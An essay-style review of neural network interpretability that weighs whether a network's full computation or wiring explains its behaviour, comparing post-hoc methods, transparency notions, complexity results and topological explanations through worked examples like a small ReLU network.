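# Network structure as an explanation of behaviour, compared with post-hoc explanation methods

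## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that chains together many multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or codes for the words of a sentence, and produces other numbers, which people read as an answer. Engineers choose the general layout, but a training procedure sets the weights, which are the numbers by which the network multiplies its intermediate results. The procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs on example data are close to the ones the engineers want.

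Anyone who has a trained network's file can inspect all of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this makes the study of networks an unusual science. Researchers know every weight, can compute the output for any input, and can alter any step of the computation as precisely as they like, which is far more than a biologist can do with a cell. Yet they typically do not know how the network performs its task. An engineer could print every operation that led a network to classify a mammogram as dense tissue and still have nothing useful to tell a radiologist who asks why. Some philosophers reply that the printout is the explanation, and that its only fault is that nobody can understand it. Others think the explanation must be drawn from the printout, or be something else entirely. Part of this dispute is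 real, and part of it comes from words like "structure" and "transparency" having several meanings, so this section defines the terms first.

### A network small enough to trace

A computation graph sets out the operations a network performs as nodes, with edges showing which result feeds which operation. Here is a network small enough to work through in one's head, called network A from here on:

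output = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

ReLU is short for "rectified linear unit". It leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−2) is 0.

Network A, drawn as a graph, has six nodes. Two are the inputs, x1 and x2, and each has an edge to its own ReLU node. Both ReLU nodes have edges to a fifth node, which computes the first ReLU node's value minus 1 minus the second's. An edge runs from that node to a final ReLU node, whose value is the output.

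For the input (3, 1), the first two ReLU nodes hold 3 and 1. The subtraction gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, the final ReLU leaves that alone, and the output is 1. Other inputs go the same way:

| Input (x1, x2) | ReLU(x1) | ReLU(x2) | After subtraction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −2) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (−2, 5) | 0 | 5 | −6 | 0 |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a trace of this kind the "straightforward explanation". Every network has one for every input, and it amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output. They think it is usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. This criticism hardly applies to network A, but the trace of a network with billions of weights has the same form and is too long for any human to read.

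Even for network A, studying the formula reveals a fact that no single row of the table contains. The output is above zero exactly when x1 is greater than 1 and also exceeds x2 by more than 1. This rule covers infinitely many inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie explanation to this kind of compression, but they require that it help somebody understand, so a compressed file isn't an explanation just because it is short.

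### Three things called "structure"

When people say that a network's structure explains its behaviour, they may mean any of three things.

The architecture is the computation graph that engineers fix before training, without the learned weights. For network A, it is roughly two inputs, a ReLU for each, a weighted sum with a constant added, and a ReLU at the end. The architecture alone does not determine the network's behaviour. For example, changing the weight on the x2 branch from −1 to +1 changes the output for (3, 1) to 3, but leaves the architecture the same.

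The trained network is the architecture and its weights. Together, they determine the output for every input. Network A was never trained, but its coefficients serve as learned weights.

A decomposition divides a network into parts and assigns each part a role. In one decomposition of network A, the x1 branch raises the output, the x2 branch lowers it, and the constant sets a threshold. In another, the constant and the x1 branch form a single part, called a "surplus detector". Both descriptions fit the graph, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

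The architecture and the weights are known, but a decomposition is a hypothesis and can be wrong. In large networks, even the parts are uncertain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the variables that matter are generally not individual neurons or weights, and that researchers have to posit them and then look for evidence, somewhat as physicists did with subatomic particles.

### What there is to explain

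In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) take their account of explanation from the philosophy of science. An explanation has an explanandum (the thing to explain), an explanans (what explains it) and a process connecting them, such as a deduction or a causal story. Much of the disagreement about networks concerns what may go into the explanans, but people also differ over the explanandum, often without noticing.

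Sometimes the question concerns one output. Why did network A return 1 for (3, 1)? The trace answers that, if anything does.

Sometimes the question concerns a general pattern of behaviour, such as why raising x2 never raises the output of network A. Traces would only give instances of this pattern. The answer is that x2 enters with a minus sign, and neither of the ReLUs it passes through lowers its output when its input rises.

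People sometimes also want to know why a model performs well or badly. Suppose someone wants network A to output x1 − x2, including negative values. It will fail whenever x2 is larger than x1. The architecture alone explains this failure, because the final ReLU cannot output a negative number whatever the weights are.

The explanation for a network's performance often lies outside the network. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015) in which a model rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was true in the data because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. The weights of such a model can show that asthma lowers the risk score, but not that the treatment is the reason.

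Erasmus and colleagues make the same distinction for a network that sorts mammograms by tissue density. They would explain a single classification by listing the weights, the connections, the values of the input image and the rule that selects the most probable class. To explain why the system matched expert assessments 77% of the time in a four-way test, they would cite the training procedure and the set of mammograms used.

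Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to explain how a network generalises, meaning how it handles data it never saw in training. They call the full trace a poor explanation, while Erasmus and colleagues call the full list of weights a genuine one, but the two sides are partly answering different questions. They would still disagree about whether a list that nobody can follow explains even a single output.

### Explanations made after the fact

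A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) studies post-hoc explanations based on input features, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. Attribution methods, which score each feature's contribution to the output, produce explanations of this kind. Other post-hoc explanations are sentences, pictures, or similar examples from the data. Lipton observes that people also explain their own decisions post hoc, since the process of deciding may be quite separate from the process of explaining. He adds that post-hoc methods are attractive in practice because they can explain an accurate but opaque model without changing it.

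An explanation made separately from the thing it explains can fail to match it, so the literature distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper's example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its output will tend to read like the reasons a person would give, but those reasons may have had no part in the model's decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer is right.

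Camburu found a way to catch some of these cases by searching for inputs on which a model that writes its own explanations would contradict itself, such as by saying that an image contains a dog and then that the same image doesn't. The model she tested did this a significant number of times. A contradiction doesn't show whether the explanations misdescribe the decision process or describe it accurately and the process itself is flawed.

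Faithfulness also comes in degrees, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts from Jacovi and Goldberg. For example, the rule "subtract x2 and 1 from x1, and report zero if the result is negative" sounds right as a description of Network A, and it gives the correct output whenever neither input is negative. But for (3, −2) the rule gives 4 and the network gives 2. Testing the rule only on positive numbers would not reveal this error.

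Defining faithfulness as accuracy about what the model does is ambiguous, because "what the model does" could mean its outputs or the steps by which it reaches them. A lookup table could match network A's outputs perfectly over a range of whole numbers without containing any ReLUs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate behavioural faithfulness (the explanation yields the same outputs as the model) from explanatory faithfulness (its intermediate steps match the model's own, layer by layer). How to measure either one is a separate problem.

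### Kinds of transparency

One can respond to an opaque model by applying post-hoc methods or by seeking a transparent model instead. Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thinks human limits allow it to vary by only a few orders of magnitude. Size matters more than the type of model on this test. A deep enough decision tree, or a linear model with enough inputs, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

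A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Network A isn't decomposable, although a person can simulate it in seconds, because its inputs, x1 and x2, don't represent anything. Lipton is wary of this notion even where it applies. In a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or infancy, so a label that seems natural for a weight may be wrong once the model includes different inputs.

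Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training procedure. Proofs show that training a linear model settles on a unique solution, but Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep network would work on a new problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) draws on Lipton's framework but uses "algorithmic transparency" for models whose mathematical route from input to output can be fully examined. Every neural network whose weights are available would seem to qualify in that second sense, so the term is nearly useless for the present question unless the writer says which sense is meant.

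Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that take inputs to outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, so her "structural" does not match any of the three structures above. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, with its actual data and hardware. Her example is a telescope on a balloon, where cosmic rays flip bits in the detector's electronics. Neither the algorithm nor the code would reveal that error.

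Creel argues that a person can have any of the three kinds of transparency without the others, and neural networks are a good example. Someone who has the weights and the input can, at least for smaller networks, trace every neuron's response to a new image and so predict the classification. But it remains unclear why the network classified the image as it did, or how much each neuron contributed. In Creel's terms, the observer knows in a sense how the code realises the algorithm but lacks functional transparency, which is also what is missing in the printout puzzle.

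She also objects to simulatability as a test of a whole model, because stepping from one input to one output covers only one path. The trace of (3, 1) through network A doesn't show that negative inputs count as zero, and a program might have one easy path, such as one that ends in an error message, while the rest is too complicated to follow. Following every possible path would be a better test, but there may be infinitely many inputs, and Creel thinks that anyone able to cover them all would already need a map of the parts and how they interact.

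### Five positions

Erasmus and colleagues hold that the complete network, weights included, already explains its outputs, but that people do not understand the explanation. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, argues that the wiring pattern can explain why a network succeeds or fails, without an account of each part's causal role. People who build interpretable-by-design models constrain the architecture or the training so that others can interpret the parts directly, and they look for the explanation in the structure they imposed. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, want researchers to uncover how trained systems work as a whole. Much of the research in that spirit looks for circuits, which are subgraphs of a trained network that supposedly carry out a particular behaviour. Defenders of input attribution hold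 that a score for each input feature can explain an output without describing the structure in between.

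## The view that the complete network is already an explanation

On one view, an engineer who prints every operation behind a neural network's classification of a mammogram has already explained that classification. Erasmus and colleagues defend this view with tools from the philosophy of science. They examine the four accounts of explanation that have had the most attention and argue that each still applies when its subject is complicated.

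### Four accounts of explanation

The oldest of the four is the deductive-nomological account, which Hempel and Oppenheim set out in 1948. On this account, explaining an event means deducing it from premises that include at least one law. For example, a steel bearing moves across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and there is now a magnet nearby. If a physicist replaces that law with a dozen more detailed ones, about friction and magnetic force, that jointly imply it, the deduction gets longer and most people will like it less, but the movement still follows from laws and facts. Similarly, the classification of a single mammogram follows by arithmetic from Erasmus and colleagues' long list of premises.

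Hempel added the inductive-statistical account for events that are only probable. A mutation in the BRCA1 gene helps to explain a patient's breast cancer because it raises the probability of the disease. New facts about the patient may raise or lower that probability, which makes the explanation better or worse, but it is still an inference from statistics to a particular case. Erasmus and colleagues give this kind of explanation when they explain the network's accuracy by its training.

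Salmon's causal-mechanical account explains an event by the causal processes that lead to it and the interactions that modify those processes. For example, noise cancellation happens because two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, meet and interfere. Erasmus and colleagues apply the account to the network by treating each layer's operations as the processes and the signals between nodes as the interactions. The fit is looser here because Salmon had in mind things that carry a physical structure through space and time, whereas a node in a computation graph is a calculation step that different chips can carry out in different ways.

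The "new mechanist" philosophers want an explanation to describe, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly produce a phenomenon, as a textbook diagram of protein synthesis does. In a network, the entities are nodes and layers, and the activity is signalling. The description could also include the hardware, but Erasmus and colleagues would stop at the nodes unless some feature of the classification depended on the circuitry. Adding entities makes a mechanism harder to follow but does not stop it from being a mechanism.

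They call the general claim the indefeasibility thesis, which holds that adding complexity to an explanation may make it worse but does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. Adding a falsehood, however, can leave no explanation at all. For example, an explanation of why salt dissolves is poor if it includes a stray remark about "hexed salt", but it fails entirely if it claims that only hexed salt dissolves, because that contradicts what we know about salt.

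Some philosophers hold that explanations are the physical mechanisms themselves, so every network has an explanation simply because it exists. Erasmus and colleagues reach the same conclusion but don't use this simpler argument. They argue that those who call for explainable AI all mean explanations that people state.

The radiologist, then, lacks understanding. Most philosophers who write on the topic agree that understanding something requires both having an explanation of it and grasping that explanation. A student can give a correct explanation long before it makes sense to her. So on this view, the familiar trade-off between accuracy and explainability is really a trade-off between accuracy and understandability.

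Erasmus and colleagues reserve the word "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. For example, if a network outputs the absolute value of its input, anyone who only cares about positive inputs can replace it with "the output equals the input", which is simpler and exactly right for those inputs. Other interpretations are approximate. One can train a decision tree to imitate a network as closely as one likes, but close imitations of useful networks tend to be enormous trees, so the gain in understanding shrinks as the accuracy improves.

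### Faithful and of no use

Camburu's thesis describes the full chain of functions that a network computes as a perfectly faithful account of the network, but of no use to a human.

Philosophers with a pragmatic view of explanation would go further and deny that the chain explains anything, because they think an explanation has to give its audience understanding. Erasmus and colleagues answer that one can choose an explanation to suit the audience without making the audience part of the definition. They also think keeping explanation and understanding separate makes it easier to say what interpretation methods improve. Their position seems right, although it is partly a recommendation about how to use the word "explanation".

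Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a position in between. They believe that a trained network that generalises contains explanations, and that the job of interpretability research is to uncover them. This makes the printout the place to look for an explanation, and it assumes that the explanation is shorter than the printout.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that a short set of rules can explain a network, at least when the network does something hard. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, without much success, and any short list of rules leaves out a lot that would improve play. The weights of a network that plays Go well have to reflect that complexity.

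Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of networks that deal with the everyday world, because so many facts about it are arbitrary. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them. No principle yields these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them. As evidence, they cite the difficulty of shrinking networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. That figure reflects the compression methods of 2019, and a count of adjustable numbers is a crude measure of whether a readable description exists. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may still find an intermediate language for describing trained networks.

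Until then, they would explain a network by its architecture, its objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) and its learning rule. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students do learn to understand those lines. Knowing the architecture, objective and learning rule also lets people build variants for new problems, whereas the trained weights alone are of little use beyond the original task.

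But the recipe doesn't answer the radiologist's question. It is the same for the mammogram that came out as dense and the next one, which came out as fatty, so it can't explain why the results differ. It is much closer to the inductive-statistical explanation of the network's overall accuracy.

### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran something like an experimental test of the value of a complete wiring diagram. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The reconstruction was good enough to start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall in simulation.

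The chip makes a good test because engineers know what a satisfying explanation of it looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. One part does arithmetic, using adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the simulated chip to see how much of this explanation the methods would recover.

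"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes jamming a chip's transistors in the "on" state, one at a time, and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Jamming any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and jamming any of 1,565 had no effect. Another 186 each stopped just one game, so a careless experimenter might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. In fact, these transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game.

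The other methods found real patterns, but few of them helped, and nobody could have assembled the engineers' description of the chip from them. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections picked out groups that store values, groups that invert signals and a group that controls the registers, the chip's small internal memories. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they singled out had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test of influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of the chip's arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. When Jonas and Kording reduced all the activity to six components, some matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory.

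The wiring was still useful, since the simulation depended on it. Jonas and Kording blame the methods rather than the neuroscientists. They think they would have done better with experiments that made the chip perform one operation at a time, or with a theory that gave them reason to look for adders. Researchers who study neural networks can run such experiments and invent better methods. But people designed the 6502, so it had a tidy description to find, and a trained network may not have one.

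An older example suggests the opposite. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) revisits Yuri Lazebnik's question of whether a biologist could fix a radio. In this example, an engineer can easily come to understand the radio by tracing its components and drawing the circuit diagram. Presumably this works because the engineer already knows what resistors and transistors do in such arrangements. Together, the radio and the chip fit Erasmus and colleagues' claim that understanding depends on the reader as well as on the diagram.

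### Getting answers out of a graph

The objection also has a mathematical version that does not depend on the limits of human readers. Someone with the whole graph and a fast computer may still be unable to compute the answers to simple questions about the graph.

A small decision tree can illustrate these questions. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use one that predicts whether someone reads or skips a message. The tree predicts "skips" if the message is long. If the message is short and starts a new thread, it predicts "reads". If the message is short and follows up a thread, it predicts "reads" when the author is known and "skips" otherwise.

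Take a short follow-up from a known author, for which the tree predicts "reads". Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study three questions that one could ask about such a case:

- What is the smallest change to the input that flips the output? Here one change will do, such as making the message long.
- What is the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of input features that guarantees the output whatever the other features are? Here it is "short" and "known author".
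- If we fix some features and leave the rest open, how many of the possible completions get a positive answer? With only "short" fixed there are four completions, and the tree predicts "reads" for three of them.

The comparison covers three classes of model, all with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, and no path through it tests the same feature twice. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs yes if the total is zero or more. A multilayer perceptron is an ordinary neural network, with layers of ReLU nodes before that final step.

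"Polynomial time" in the table below means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is the usual standard for a manageable problem. NP-complete problems have solutions that are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. coNP-complete problems have counterexamples that are quick to check. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than both, because they would stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and computer scientists generally consider them harder still.

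| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

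The proofs show where the differences come from. An algorithm can find the smallest change in a decision diagram by working up from the leaves and recording at each node how many features must flip to reach the opposite answer. In a perceptron, each feature raises or lowers the total independently of the others, so it is always best to flip the most influential features first. Neither method works for a multilayer perceptron, because ReLU layers can represent any logical formula. A fast general method for counting completions would also count the solutions of any logical formula, and counting those solutions is a standard example of an intractable problem.

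Barceló and colleagues also find a gap between shallow and deep networks, though showing it requires a finer-grained analysis and an unproved assumption about complexity classes. For networks whose weights have a limited number of digits, finding the smallest input change that alters the output is harder with 36 layers than with 6. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds that questions of the form "how much could I change and still get the same answer?" are also easier to answer for perceptrons and decision diagrams than for multilayer perceptrons.

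These are worst-case results about whole classes of model, so a given network may be much easier to analyse than the table suggests, and one as small as network A poses no difficulty. The table also doesn't give a clean ranking of the classes. Most people think of decision trees as readable, but finding a tree's smallest sufficient reasons is NP-complete. Counting a perceptron's completions exactly is as hard as counting a deep network's, even though a perceptron is a single line of arithmetic. There are, however, fast ways to approximate the count for perceptrons that multilayer perceptrons lack. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have defined interpretability, but they show that basic questions about a model can be intractable even with complete access to it.

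### Conditions that make no difference

People who recommend decision trees usually say that the path an input takes explains the prediction. Izza and colleagues checked whether all the conditions on such paths are necessary. In the message tree, half the paths contain one that isn't:

| Path | Prediction | Conditions that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Skips | Long |
| Short, new thread | Reads | Short, new thread |
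| Short, follow-up, unknown author | Skips | Follow-up, unknown author |
| Short, follow-up, known author | Reads | Short, known author |

In the last row, the "follow-up" condition is not needed for the prediction, because a short message from a known author also gets "reads" in a new thread. The condition is on the path because the tree tests the thread before the author.

Larger decision trees can have more redundant conditions in their paths. Izza and colleagues examined a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, built by a tool that produces optimal sparse trees in order to make models interpretable. For one path with five conditions, they tried all eight combinations of values for three of the conditions, and the prediction never changed, so 60% of the path was redundant. They also prove that for some functions even the smallest possible tree has redundancy, and that the redundant part can be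 arbitrarily larger than the part that matters. In their experiments, they found redundancy in trees from many different learning algorithms and in trees printed in textbooks and research papers.

Izza and colleagues' algorithms remove the redundancy in polynomial time, and the time taken is negligible in practice. They find a set of conditions from which none can be removed without losing the guarantee of the prediction. A different set with fewer conditions might also guarantee it. The NP-complete entry for decision diagrams, which also holds for trees, is for finding the smallest such set.

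### What defenders can answer

Erasmus and colleagues could accept all of this, because the complexity results measure how much work it takes to get an answer from the graph, and the graph determines the answer however long that takes. With enough time, anyone could try every input, whether there are eight, as in the message tree, or about 10³⁰, as in a model with a hundred yes/no features. Similarly, a mathematical proof can be too long for anyone to hold in mind and still be a proof. A shorter proof is worth looking for, but it would be a better explanation of a theorem that already has one.

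The reply works, but it makes every network explainable as long as someone has its weights. A hospital therefore can't use explainability to choose between two such networks. Erasmus and colleagues seem to accept this, since they think that people who demand explainable systems should demand understandable explanations instead.

Redundant conditions are a harder problem for defenders of this view, because they add irrelevant information as well as length. The defenders say that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in the way that the hex on the salt is. But much of it can be irrelevant to a single output. The full trace of network A on the input (−2, 5) includes x2 = 5, yet the output would be zero for any x2 because x1 is below 1. Someone who reads the trace as a list of reasons may well conclude that x2 mattered.

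Their best answer is probably the one they give about the salt, that an irrelevant premise makes an explanation worse but doesn't stop it from being an explanation. On that reading, Izza and colleagues' algorithms are interpretation in exactly their sense, since they take a poor explanation of a prediction and return a better one of the same prediction. This takes almost no computation for trees, but for a multilayer network even checking that a proposed shortening is valid is coNP-complete.

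## What the wiring pattern explains without the weights

Defenders of topological explanation use only facts about how a network's parts connect, such as how many units a layer has, and ask whether the network would have behaved differently if those facts had been different. Rabiza recommends this approach especially for large networks, because a property of the whole pattern of connections is no harder to state when the network grows. He doubts that anyone can explain such a network piece by piece, since what each part does depends on so many others.

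The word "topological" here covers two kinds of property. Some are properties of graphs, such as the number of edges at a node or the average number of steps between two nodes. Others are properties of shapes that survive any stretching or bending without tearing, such as the hole in a rubber ring. Researchers have found both kinds in neural networks, but a shape in a network's weights doesn't describe its wiring.

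### Kostić's four conditions

Rabiza takes his test for a topological explanation from Kostić (2022), in *Topological Explanations*, where one example is an epidemic. An infection spreads as fast as it does because the population is a small-world network, in which a few steps link almost any two people. On Kostić's account, a system's having property F topologically explains its having property G if and only if four conditions hold:

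- T1: The system has F, and F is a topological property.
- T2: The system has G, and G is an empirical property, such as a rate of infection.
- T3: If the system had had a different topological property instead of F, it would have had a different empirical property instead of G.
- T4: The fact that the system has F answers the question of why it has G.

T1 separates topological explanations from other kinds, such as statistical ones, T2 requires an empirical fact to explain, and T4 ties the explanation to the question someone asked. T3 matters most because it separates explanations from correlations. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm, which would have come even if the barometer had been broken.

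T3 does not require F to cause G. Rabiza prefers an experiment that changes F and observes G, but he also accepts simulations, sound reasoning about how such systems function, and proofs that G had to follow from F.

### Two classes on a line

Rabiza's clearest case, which comes with a proof, is from Olah's blog post *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014). A network receives one number, x, and has to sort it into class A or class B. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3. Class B has two pieces, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1, so A lies between them.

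If the network has one hidden unit, a node between the input and the output, that unit computes sigmoid(wx + b), where w and b are learned weights and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The output node then compares the result with a threshold. As x increases, the hidden value rises steadily if w is positive, falls steadily if w is negative, and stays constant if w is zero. A threshold on it can therefore separate the classes at no more than one point on the x line. The task requires one cut between −0.8 and 0 and another between 0 and 0.8, so the network fails whatever w and b are. Adding more layers of one unit each doesn't help, because a chain of steadily rising or falling functions still rises or falls steadily.

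Two hidden units let the network divide the input line at two points, which Olah places at −1/2 and 1/2. For example, the first unit could compute sigmoid(20(x + 1/2)) and the second sigmoid(20(x − 1/2)). The network classifies x as A if the first value exceeds the second by more than 1/2.

| x | True class | First unit | Second unit | Difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | B |
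| 0 | A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | A |
| 0.8 | B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | B |

Olah also gives a two-dimensional version, in which class A is a disc and class B is a ring around it. No network with only two units per layer can separate them perfectly, however many layers it has. If a layer stretches and bends the plane reversibly, the ring still surrounds the disc and no straight line divides them. If a layer collapses the plane onto a line, some points of the two classes land on top of each other. With a third unit, the network can lift the disc out of the ring into a third dimension.

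### Possible is not the same as achieved

Rabiza applies the four conditions to the one-dimensional case. F stands for having one hidden unit, G for failing to classify the data, and T3 becomes the claim that a network with two or more hidden units would classify the data accurately.

The proof shows only that the network must fail with one hidden unit and can succeed with two. If both units have the same weights, the network still makes a single cut and fails as it did with one unit. Training has to find weights that put the cuts in the right places, and the wiring doesn't guarantee that it will.

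Kostić offers a way to fix this. When an outcome is mathematically necessary, he takes the question to be why no other outcome is possible. The counterfactual is then that a different topology would have made another outcome possible. With this counterfactual, T3 holds for Olah's example. The wiring explains why a one-unit network cannot classify the data, but explaining why a particular two-unit network does classify it requires the weights.

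The proof also gives little indication of how poorly a network must perform. Olah trained a network with two hidden units on the disc and the ring, and it reached 80% accuracy. He suspects that such networks can get arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy by stretching the tangled parts very thin. He also doubts that the images of one kind of animal completely surround those of another, though subtler tangles may occur in real data.

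His proof covers smooth functions such as the sigmoid, but not the ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero and so cannot be reversed. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) extends this line of argument to ReLU networks, using two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space as the classes. The last layer separates classes with a flat plane, so the earlier layers have to unlink the rings first. But the linking number, which is how many times one ring winds through the other, stays the same under any continuous deformation in which the rings don't collide. A narrow ReLU network therefore has to fold the space to unlink them.

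### Ten thousand random wirings

Proofs like these cover small or specially shaped problems. Stier and Granitzer ran a broader test in *Structural Analysis of Sparse Neural Networks* (2019). They generated 10,000 random graphs with 50 to 500 vertices, directed the edges so that no path formed a loop, and placed each graph between an input layer for image pixels and an output layer for the ten digits. They then trained each network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

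About half the graphs came from a method for generating small-world networks, and the rest from one that gives a few vertices very many edges. The trained networks' accuracies clustered near 15%, 30% and 94%. Stier and Granitzer then tried to predict accuracy from the graphs alone. Their best predictor, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), accounted for 97% of the variation in accuracy among graphs not used to train it.

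Rabiza singles out one property, the variance in eccentricity. A vertex's eccentricity is its distance from the vertex furthest away, so a high variance means the graph mixes short and long paths. Accurate networks tended to have a high variance. Rabiza argues that a lower variance would have made them worse, because short paths help the training signal travel through the network and long paths allow more steps of processing. He points out that residual networks, a very successful design, also mix short and long paths.

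The argument is reasonable, but eccentricity plays a small part in Stier and Granitzer's results. When the forest could use every property, it assigned 91% of the importance to the number of sinks (vertices with no outgoing edges) and only 0.2% to eccentricity variance. The share for eccentricity variance rose to 30% after Stier and Granitzer withheld the numbers of vertices, edges, sources (vertices with no incoming edges) and sinks, all of which affect how many weights the network can train. Those four counts alone predicted accuracy almost as well as the full set of properties, explaining 96.6% of the variation compared with 97.1%.

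A bottleneck could plausibly explain why sinks matter, though Stier and Granitzer did not test this. Sinks feed the output layer, and some graphs had only one, so all the information those networks used to tell ten digits apart had to pass through a single number. This resembles Olah's bottleneck, although here a perfect score isn't strictly impossible. If this explanation is right, the wiring does explain much of the difference in accuracy, but through a simpler property than the one Rabiza chose.

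The experiment is fairly good evidence that accuracy depends on the wiring in some respect, because Stier and Granitzer built the different wirings themselves and trained them. But it shows only a correlation between eccentricity and accuracy. To show that accuracy depends on eccentricity, someone would have to vary eccentricity while keeping the number of sinks and the other measures of size the same.

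### Shapes in the weights and activations

Rabiza also discusses other studies that look for shapes inside trained networks. In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) examined the filters in image networks, which are small patches of weights that a network slides across an image. A three-by-three filter has nine numbers, so it can be treated as a point in nine-dimensional space. The researchers trained 100 networks on MNIST, collected 6,400 first-layer filters and kept the 30% in the most crowded regions. Those points lay roughly on a circle. Each filter on the circle detects an edge, and the angle of the edge rotates steadily around the circle.

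They confirmed the circle with persistent homology, a method for finding shapes in scattered points. It joins all points closer together than some distance, then gradually increases that distance and records when each hole appears and fills in. Holes that last over a wide range of distances probably reflect the shape of the data, while those that fill in quickly are usually noise.

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson then ran an experiment. They trained networks with the same architecture on MNIST in three ways, and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Every version scored about 99% on MNIST. These are the average results on SVHN from three runs:

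| First-layer filters | Accuracy on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Fixed to an ideal circle of edge detectors | 28% |
| Fixed to random values | 12% |
| Learned in the usual way | 11% |

The accuracy changed when the experimenters changed the filters, which is evidence that it depends on them. But they changed only the filters' weights. The wiring was the same in all three versions, so it can't explain the difference in accuracy.

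It is also uncertain whether the circle itself caused the improvement. The fixed filters were clean edge detectors, and a few edge detectors at scattered angles might have helped nearly as much without forming a clear circle. Networks trained in the usual way had produced the rough circle that led to the experiment, yet they did no better on SVHN than networks with random filters. Rabiza counts the experiment among the clearest manipulations in the literature, but notes that nobody tested removing the circle from a network that had already learned it.

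Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, tried to predict how much worse a network would do on new images than on its training images. They ran the training images through the network and measured how strongly the activations of each pair of nodes were correlated. Treating strongly correlated nodes as connected, they used persistent homology to calculate how long the holes in the resulting structure lasted on average and where the middle of their lifespans fell. They then used a linear formula to estimate the gap between training and test performance from those two numbers. Rabiza reports that their predictions of test accuracy were off by 4.6% to 8.45%.

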